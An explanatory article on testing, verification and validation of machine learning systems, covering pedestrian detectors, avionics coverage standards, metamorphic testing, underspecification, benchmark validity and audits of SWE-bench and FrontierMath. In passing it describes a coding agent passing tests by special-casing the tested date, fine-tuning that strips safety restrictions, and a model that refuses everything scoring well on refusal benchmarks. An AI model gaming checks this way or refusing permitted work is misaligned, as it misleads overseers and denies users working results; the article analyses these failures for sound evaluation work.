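# Verification and validation of machine learning systems, and why testing lags behind capability

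## What verification and validation mean for a machine learning system

Engineers verify and validate a product before people rely on it. Verification means checking that the product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use in the conditions where people use it. US government agencies usually treat both as part of a wider activity called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plant have verified and validated their products for decades. Their methods depend on designers having decided how the product should behave and being able to point to the part responsible for each behaviour.

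Machine learning breaks that assumption. In machine learning, a program derives its procedure from large numbers of examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Face recognition, machine translation, driver assistance and chatbots all depend on it. People often complain that testing of these systems lags behind their capability, but this complaint conflates several problems with different causes.

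### Four terms and a pedestrian detector

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, is preparing a draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In NIST's *Outline* (2025) of that draft, evaluation is the broadest term, covering any documented way of finding out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are kinds of evaluation with different goals. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure some characteristic, such as the number of questions in a fixed dataset that a system answers correctly. Other methods, such as interviewing users, count as evaluation but not as testing.

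A software provider verifies a system by checking it against the client's specification, while the client validates it by checking that it meets the needs of the business. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the context. A developer can therefore verify a product alone but would struggle to validate it without outside help.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, asked for comments on how to define "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation". Machine learning researchers usually use "validation" to mean scoring an unfinished model on examples kept out of its training, in order to tune it. This development step gives little evidence of whether the finished product will be useful to anyone.

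A pedestrian detector is a trained program that marks any person in the images from a camera behind a car's windscreen, and the car brakes if the person is in its path. Suppose the carmaker requires the detector to find at least 99% of the pedestrians in 10,000 labelled street photographs. The supplier runs the detector on the photographs, it finds 99.4%, and verification succeeds. But nearly all the photographs show daytime streets. On an unlit road, the detector misses a worker in a jacket with reflective strips. It still meets the carmaker's requirement, but it fails validation because the driver wanted a car that avoids hitting people at night as well.

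Those numbers are invented, but the failure has a real counterpart. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but not on dark roads. Clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see may also hide them from the sensors, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The institute drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a track, with the crosswalk either unlit or lit at one of two levels. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and that neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one run, so a car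 already on sale could do the task. The trials measured what the cars did, not what their makers had specified, so they show a failure of validation after successful verification only if the Honda and Mazda had met their makers' own requirements.

### How engineers check ordinary critical software

Aircraft software shows the conventional method at its strictest. Engineers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for each of these, and test the code against them, keeping a record of how they are linked. Under DO-178C, the current standard for such software, engineers trace each requirement down to the code that implements it and each line of code back up to a requirement, as Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains. This exposes both requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody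 asked for. At level D, engineers need trace only to the high-level requirements, but at levels A to C, where failures are more dangerous, they must trace all the way to the source code.

They must also show that they have tested enough. Coverage measures how much of the possible inputs or behaviour a set of tests has exercised. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a demanding form used for critical code. Roughly, a set of tests achieves it when the tests show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) introduced the measure to working engineers.

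Consider a hand-written rule: brake if an obstacle lies within stopping distance and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h, or if the driver presses the pedal. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- With an obstacle ahead, the car moving fast and the pedal up, the car must brake.
- Remove the obstacle, and it must not.
- Restore the obstacle but slow the car to walking pace, and again it must not.
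- Keep that slow speed and press the pedal, and it must brake.

Each condition has now changed the result while the others stayed fixed. A decision with $n$ independent conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests to show this, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. With 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of about a million. NASA calls for 100% MC/DC on safety-critical software and lists comparable standards for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants.

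With this discipline, an engineer can also trace a failed test to the responsible lines of code, fix them, and use the recorded links to identify which other tests to repeat.

### What training changes

Expert systems and other AI programs that follow human-written rules fit this scheme easily. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is about machine learning, where nobody writes the rules, and sets these other programs aside because for a tester they are "just software".

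A neural network, the usual kind of trained model, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for all the examples, often many times. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions. The Department of Defense notes that the parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task.

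So no line of code corresponds to "detect a child stepping out from behind a parked van". The detector's code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and processing a single photograph executes nearly all of it. A tester could reach almost complete code coverage with one image and learn almost nothing about how the detector treats pedestrians. Often there is no complete specification to test against either, since nobody can write out in full what a pedestrian looks like.

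Engineers normally manage a complicated product by dividing it into units, testing each one, and then testing the connections between them. NIST considers this hard to apply to many AI systems, because a model's behaviour is difficult to predict and training examples can interact in ways that are hard to analyse. Testers of physical machines also rely on similar conditions producing similar behaviour. If an aircraft flies well at two nearby speeds, it will very probably fly well between them, and physics predicts exceptions such as the approach to the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that trained models can behave unacceptably at intermittent points anywhere in the range of inputs, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Good average results are therefore weak evidence about the worst case, and testers have to search for it separately.

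Repeating a test is also harder. A detector may return the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same pixels, but nobody can reproduce those pixels on a track where the light keeps changing, and a tiny difference can flip the result. A language model's output usually varies even when the input is identical, because the software around the model picks each next word partly at random from a list of likely ones. The same request can produce a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. A single pass therefore shows only that the system can succeed, and estimating how often it succeeds takes many runs.

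Updates perhaps cause the most trouble in practice. Retraining alters parameters that every behaviour shares, so an update meant to improve detection at night might weaken detection of cyclists by day, and the code would not show it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore treats each retrained model as a new version that needs evaluating again, for as long as the model stays in service. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* that fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, can even remove safety restrictions that were in place when the original model was tested, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

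*Verification and Validation of Systems in which AI is a Key Element*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory publication, keeps the general definitions of verification and validation but argues that the methods have to change.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained function. A system is the model plus everything it needs to do a job. The detector's model turns an image into a set of marked outlines. The system also includes the camera, the windscreen in front of it, the software that decides when to brake, the brakes and the driver. The car can brake too late even if the model has excellent scores. Knowledge of the model and of its use is also divided between people. NIST points out that the developer understands the model but may not know how customers will use it, while the end user knows the purpose but lacks the technical insight.

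An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to finish a task. In a coding agent, a program called the scaffold lets a language model read files, run commands and see the results. Suppose a programmer tells the agent that customers cannot export records dated before 1970. The agent searches the project, edits a file, runs the project's automated tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for dozens of steps. Verification might mean checking that all the automated tests now pass. Validation means checking that customers can export their records, that the people who maintain the project would accept the change, and that the change broke nothing else. An agent could pass verification by writing a special exception for the one date the tests use, but customers would still be unable to export their other records from before 1970.

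The detector has a fixed task, so a tester can at least list the kinds of road, weather and pedestrian that matter, whereas the coding agent's task changes with each user's request. The Department of Defense says that testers of such generative models may have to find out which other tasks the model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the specified one. Agents also add new variables to the test. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the site of Singapore's AI safety institute, lists the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold, and the configuration of the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works. A change in any of these may change the score even if the model stays the same.

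### Who tests, and what each group means by a test

Three communities do most of this work, and they do not mean the same thing by a test.

Academic researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are meant for comparing models. If every model faces the same tasks, differences in score should reflect differences between models. According to the National Academies, computer vision had existed for decades before systematic testing began in earnest in the early 1980s, because data was scarce and researchers disagreed over what to measure. The best-known example of a benchmark is the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the organisers kept the answers to the test images secret.

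TEVV is a term from defence and safety engineering. Engineers in these fields want assurance, meaning a bound or guarantee on how badly a system can behave under stated conditions. The Department of Defense uses tests to characterise a system's performance and risk, and to inform the engineers who design it and the officials who buy it.

Frontier-model evaluators, the youngest group, examine the most capable general-purpose models, often for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and call their tests "evals". Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the approach to cybersecurity and include both the leading developers and outside bodies such as METR and Apollo Research in this group. They judge it the closest to AI developers and the furthest from traditional TEVV. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Provoking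 such behaviour gives the developer something concrete to repair, but failing to provoke it is ambiguous, since the model may be safe or the attackers may have missed the right approach.

All three groups would test the pedestrian detector differently. The benchmark researcher would rank it against four other detectors on the same photographs. The safety engineer would want to know how often it fails in rain at dusk, and what the car does when it fails. The red-teamer would try to design a shirt that hides its wearer from the detector.

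In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six approaches, and assigned 57% to benchmarking, 10% to evals and about 8% to TEVV. They chose the papers for variety and mainly from recent AI research, and they concede that benchmarking may be overrepresented, so the figures are a rough guide to that literature and don't measure how much testing of each kind is done. They also give examples of the same term being used for different things. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a model is safe to release, while businesses use the phrase for finding out whether a model can take over a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" for measuring capabilities in one article and for identifying risks in another. A company's announcement that it has evaluated a model therefore means little unless the kind of evaluation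 is known.

### Three senses of lag

The claim that testing lags behind capability can mean that tests become too easy before anyone has built replacements. A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. If a harder benchmark takes longer to build than models take to master it, developers and buyers will spend part of their time without a test that can tell those models apart. For example, two coding agents might pass every available task, and a customer couldn't tell from the results which was better. The remedy would be to produce difficult tests faster.

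The claim that testing lags behind capability can also mean that test methods cannot support the conclusions people need. Whoever approves a car for sale, or gives an agent access to a company's code, needs to know what the system will do in situations nobody has tried. A new and difficult test still yields only a score on its own items. The pedestrian detector could have this problem even with many unsolved test images left, and more tests of the same kind would not solve it, because the difficulty is in inferring from a score how the system will behave elsewhere.

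A third meaning is that testing receives much less money and staff than development. This difference doesn't prove that testing is underfunded, since checking a product may cost less than inventing it. It does harm when nobody funds the use of existing methods, or when better methods would exist if somebody had funded the research.

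## Stating what the system must do

To verify a system, engineers need a requirement to check it against, and for a trained model they rarely have a complete one. This is because developers mostly use machine learning when they can recognise a right answer but cannot write the rule that produces it. If somebody could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, a programmer could code that rule directly. Training instead searches a large space of candidate programs for one that performs well on examples, as Giray explains in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020). Sometimes, however, engineers train a network to imitate a slow calculation, and can then check its answers against that calculation.

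Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary's "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but also includes cyclists and the passengers of parked cars. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a definition in terms of legs, torso, arms and head replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four more.

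Developers therefore supply examples, which serve partly as a specification. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest treating the training data as detailed requirements. The white paper likewise calls for datasets to be as correct, complete and consistent as a written specification. But *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) finds no clear way to express this implicit specification in a formal language, which makes it hard to prove that a detector satisfies it. Tests can also miss gaps in the data, because test photographs often come from the same collection as the training photographs. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, the detector may never learn to find them, and the tests will not reveal the problem.

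### Requirements for a detector and a coding agent

Developers can still specify much of what a system must do. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) want the specification for pedestrian detection to list the poses and movements to recognise, along with anything that may make people harder to see, such as lighting, clothing or an object in the way. They also want it to set a detection range and limits on error for each driving situation.

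*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that researchers built in a simulator as a demonstration. Their top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missing a pedestrian. The "only if" rules out ghost braking, an emergency stop for something that isn't a person. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system missed, but has no chance to counteract a ghost stop. The detailed requirements apply when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres:

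- The detector identifies pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of those within 50 m.
- It makes no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian in more than one image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.

These requirements hold only on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright, so a person lying in the road is outside the specification. SMIRK's developers chose such easy conditions so that they could complete the argument for its safety. They took the 93% figure from an example in existing guidance, then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. In their stated rationale, they don't derive the figure from an acceptable rate of injury, so a tester can verify that SMIRK meets it without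 learning whether it is strict enough.

Automotive engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found it difficult to specify a whole perception system. One described running several algorithms in parallel on the same task. Each algorithm can then have a modest requirement, because they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If three algorithms each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, all three miss the same one about once in 8,000 cases. This calculation doesn't hold if the misses share a cause, such as darkness, which could make two camera algorithms fail at once.

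The carmaker from the previous section, whose detector passed on daytime photographs and failed at night, could write a better requirement (again with invented figures): the detector must find people standing, walking or using a wheelchair 10 to 50 m away, on lit and unlit roads, in dry weather and rain. It must miss no more than 1% of them *in any one combination* of lighting, weather and clothing. The italicised words matter most, because an overall average would let thousands of easy daytime photographs outweigh the failures at night.

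Suppose again that the coding agent must fix a fault that prevents customers from exporting records dated before 1970. The user's requirement might be "fix the fault without acting outside the task".

| Part of the requirement | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | Records from many early dates, including dates the agent has not seen, export with the right contents | Whether the agent repaired the cause or hid the symptom |
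| Break nothing else | Every test that passed before the change still passes | Whether the change harms behaviour that no test covers |
| Stay within the task | The agent edited no file outside the project, altered no existing test and contacted no outside server | Whether the repair needed each of the changes |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to write down. A rule such as "edit only the export code" is easy to check, but it forbids the right repair if the fault is in a date library that the billing code also uses. A looser rule would let the agent rewrite the whole library for no reason. Users cannot list in advance every action they would object to, so a list of forbidden actions only approximates what they want, just as a set of labelled photographs only approximates the concept of a pedestrian.

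### Deciding whether an output is right

A tester also needs a test oracle, which is the known answer, rule, program or person that decides whether a test's output is correct. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that lack a usable oracle, which she called "non-testable". Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) repeat her term in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* and argue that machine learning makes the problem harder because the same test can produce different outputs. If the detector's camera takes ten images a second, it produces 36,000 an hour, none of which comes with a correct answer.

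The usual substitute is human labelling, in which people mark, for example, every pedestrian in each test image. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) says that companies often buy labels from specialist firms, which can be expensive. Labels can also be wrong, or arbitrary when more than one is defensible, such as "bucket" and "oranges" for a picture of a bucket of oranges. Marijan and Gotlieb describe a method called DeepGini, which reduces the work by selecting inputs for which the model gives similar probabilities to every possible answer. It will tend to miss inputs on which the model is confident but wrong, which may be the most dangerous.

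Testers can instead run several systems built for the same job on the same input and have a program compare the outputs. Weyuker called these systems pseudo-oracles. Agreement is weak evidence that the outputs are correct, because separate systems can contain the same error. For example, five detectors trained mostly on daytime photographs might all miss the road worker in reflective strips. Disagreement is more useful because it shows people where to look. In research that Seca reviews, Liem and Panichella found ambiguous labels by measuring how much several models' predictions diverged on each image.

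Metamorphic testing does not require the tester to know the correct output. The tester chooses a metamorphic relation, which is a rule that a certain change to the input must change the output in a known way or leave it unchanged. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example of an image classifier whose output should stay almost the same when the tester slightly brightens the picture. The original input is the source test, and the altered one is the follow-up test.

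### A metamorphic test for the detector

Take a street photograph 752 pixels wide. In the source test, the detector marks one person, in a box running from column 100 to column 140, counted from the left. For the follow-up test, the tester flips the photograph left to right. The person is still there, so the detector should mark a box from column 752 − 140 = 612 to column 752 − 100 = 652. In general, if the image has width $W$, a box from $x_1$ to $x_2$ should move to

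$$[\,W - x_2,\; W - x_1\,],$$

within a tolerance of a few pixels. If the detector marks nothing in the flipped photograph, or marks a box somewhere else, at least one of its two outputs is wrong. The tester knows this although nobody has labelled the photograph, and can repeat the test on a million others.

A mirror test cannot catch an error that the detector makes in both the original image and its mirror image. If the detector misses a road worker in both, or mistakes a lamp post for a person in both, the two outputs agree and the test passes. For the same reason, a detector that never marks anything would pass every mirror test.

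Other relations can close part of this gap. The tester can paste a person into a picture of an empty road and require one new box in the right place, which the do-nothing detector would fail to produce. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's ability to propose metamorphic relations, includes this one among its relations for vehicle perception. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) applies a similar relation to the whole car, in which adding a pedestrian in front of the vehicle should reduce its speed. But these tests depend on convincing images, and Marijan and Gotlieb report that those generated by DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving models, were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems.

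A relation can also be wrong. *DeepTest* (2017) notes that after some changes, such as rotating the image, the correct steering angle may differ widely, so not every violation is a fault. People must still use their judgement, but once per relation instead of once per image, which is much less work. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) reports that the method found thousands of prediction errors, and that accuracy improved after retraining on the generated images. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) observes that relations are useful even when they are imperfect or fall short of a full specification.

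### Equal scores, different models

If the supplier trains the detector twice with the same code and photographs, and both versions find 99.4% of the pedestrians in the test set, the carmaker still can't safely assume that the two are interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. It calls a training process underspecified if the process could return many different models that do equally well on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data. The test score doesn't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

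Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and $D$ the number of days for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I .$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$ give growth of 0.2 a day, so checking forecasts against early cases cannot distinguish between them. Yet in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 12%.

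D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on the most heavily corrupted versions of those pictures in the ImageNet-C benchmark, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

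| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The averages fall because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in testing and those met later. The last column shows underspecification. The models were practically tied on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones, and a model's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted pictures. A larger and more accurate network showed the same pattern. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, whose pictures are natural. The experiment therefore shows that models with nearly equal ordinary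 scores can differ when conditions change, but not that they will differ under every change.

D'Amour and colleagues' remedy is to state the required behaviour and test it directly. Testers can score important groups of inputs separately, as in the carmaker's revised requirement, change the test conditions, or compare altered versions of the same input, as in the mirror test. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that a result applies to the individual trained model and not to the method that produced it, which is another reason to re-evaluate a detector after retraining, even if the data hasn't changed.

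### Whether a test measures the quality it is named for

Requirements for language models often name an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and a benchmark stands in for it. Construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for traits that can't be measured directly, such as personality, is the degree to which a benchmark's score supports claims about that quality. For example, GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it reasons well in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and the model may have seen similar ones in training.

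Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers make this connection. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

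Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used some artificial ones. At least 27% drew some of their items from data that was easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

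These percentages describe what researchers reported. A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its paper never argues the point. Classifying the papers also required judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, in nearly half of cases, a buyer who relies on a published benchmark will find no argument in its paper that the benchmark measures what the buyer cares about.

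In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues checked the scores themselves in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings. Two benchmarks should rank the models similarly if they measure the same quality, and less similarly if they measure different ones. Benchmarks for the same safety quality often agreed only weakly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two groups as within each group, so the scores gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

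BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, the BBQ accuracy rankings agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its reported bias score by making the model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

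Desai and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may cover several distinct qualities, so valid benchmarks could disagree, and that a single general ability might raise a model's scores on many unrelated tests. Some benchmarks also behaved as their designers intended. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on refusal benchmarks.

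The study excluded tasks with more than one turn, so it doesn't cover coding agents, but the same doubt applies to them. If a benchmark counts a fault as fixed whenever the automated tests pass, its score measures only what a program can check.

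## Building the tests

Turning a requirement into a set of tests takes five steps. The tester chooses which conditions to cover, collects or writes cases, determines the correct answer to each, measures how well people do on them, and keeps the set away from the models being tested. Mistakes at any step are easy to miss because a faulty test still produces a score.

### Choosing the conditions

Suppose the carmaker's engineers list ten conditions that could affect the pedestrian detector, such as lighting, weather, clothing, distance and posture, and allow four values for each. That makes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Staging all of them on a track, at one a minute around the clock, would take about two years.

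Testers of ordinary software often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every combination of values from any two conditions to appear in at least one test case. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, so the tests must cover 720 combinations. But each case covers 45 of them, one from each pair, and a program can find a few dozen cases that cover all 720.

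Pairwise testing is a reliable way to save cases only if failures depend on no more than two values. A pairwise set would contain at least one worker in reflective strips on an unlit road, but if the detector missed such workers only when it was also raining, the set could easily skip the failure. There are 7,680 combinations of three values and each case includes 120 of them, so 30 cases cover at most 3,600, fewer than half. The carmaker's revised requirement limits misses in any one combination of lighting, weather and clothing. To check it, the engineers need all 64 combinations of those three conditions and many photographs of each, since they can't measure a miss rate of 1% from one photograph. Any scheme for choosing combinations also leaves out conditions that nobody listed.

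Engineers also need test cases from a source separate from the training data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a verification dataset that developers produce independently. It may include cases that would be out of place in training because a tester chose them to probe a particular weakness, such as fifty staged photographs of wheelchair users at night.

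No such list can be written for the coding agent's open-ended task. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes a consensus among developers, outside evaluators and government bodies that safety tests of general-purpose models cover only a few of the possible threats in each area. Apollo Research based this on its impression from conversations, not on a survey. It also expected the problem to grow, since testers have more to cover when a model can do more.

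### Coverage inside the network

Since code coverage reveals almost nothing about a trained model, some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, each of which outputs a number for every input. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$,

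$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{output}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|} .$$

If one photograph activates 300 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second activates 100 others, the two together give 40% coverage.

DeepXplore altered inputs to both raise neuron coverage and make several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in networks trained on five well-known datasets. But searching for disagreement finds errors on its own, so the result did not show whether raising coverage helped.

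*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether activating more neurons produces better tests. It took existing algorithms that alter images to fool a network and added a reward for activating more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural images, and a bias towards particular outputs. One plausible reason is that bizarre images easily activate rarely used neurons. Neuron coverage also differs fundamentally from MC/DC, the measure for aircraft code, which exercises conditions that an engineer wrote for a purpose. Nobody has specified what a given neuron is for, so activating it does not verify any intended behaviour.

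No single measure has replaced it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) proposed "surprise adequacy", which measures how far the network's internal response to an input is from its responses to the training examples. This helps testers find unfamiliar inputs, while DeepGini picks out inputs on which the model is uncertain. Both help testers decide what to label next. A list of road conditions is still more useful for arguing that a car is safe, because an engineer can explain what it means to have left one out.

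### Fixing the answers

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes both its tasks and its answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and keep reports of faults together with the changes that repaired them. Each task gives the model a fault report from one of 12 public projects and the code from before the repair. A program then marks the model's repair with two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group fails until the fault is repaired, and the other should pass both before and after. Reusing the projects' tests saves work, but the programmers wrote those tests to check their own repairs, not every repair that would work.

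OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In about a third, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one task, the model must make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation, but the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. One such task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three, because the original programmers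 had fixed all three in one change.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, had similar problems, even though answers in mathematics ought to be clearer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the set. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

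| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%), all ones that o3 often failed | 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by automatic filter, then the 286 that it flagged (39.1%) in depth | 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set) according to AI agents with a researcher's final judgement, 249 (34.1%) according to engineers |
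| FrontierMath | The whole set of 350 problems, by AI-assisted review and then by people | 135 corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the set |

The last column can't be used to rank the three benchmarks, because the auditors selected tasks differently. OpenAI examined only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that were hard for its model. Tests that reject correct answers would be concentrated there, so the 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362 tasks. Those may instead have tests that accept bad repairs, which this audit would have missed. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks matter for interpreting the scores, because a model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%.

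OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the entire set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

Trying the tasks on people would expose many of these flaws. If three competent programmers each produce a working repair and the tests reject all three, the tests are probably wrong. Human attempts also give the scores a scale. METR, a non-profit evaluator, rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize foundation, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample drawn from its staff's peers.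 If those people were unusually fast or slow, every estimated task length would be wrong, though comparisons between models on the same tasks would be less affected.

### Keeping the set secret

The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests explain part of this, and lucky guesses perhaps explain another part. A model might also have seen the original fix.

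Contamination occurs when test items leak into training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of public text and code, so the material in a benchmark built from public projects may be in the training data before the benchmark is published. A model can then reproduce an answer from its training instead of working it out, as Pillay (2024) explains in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*.

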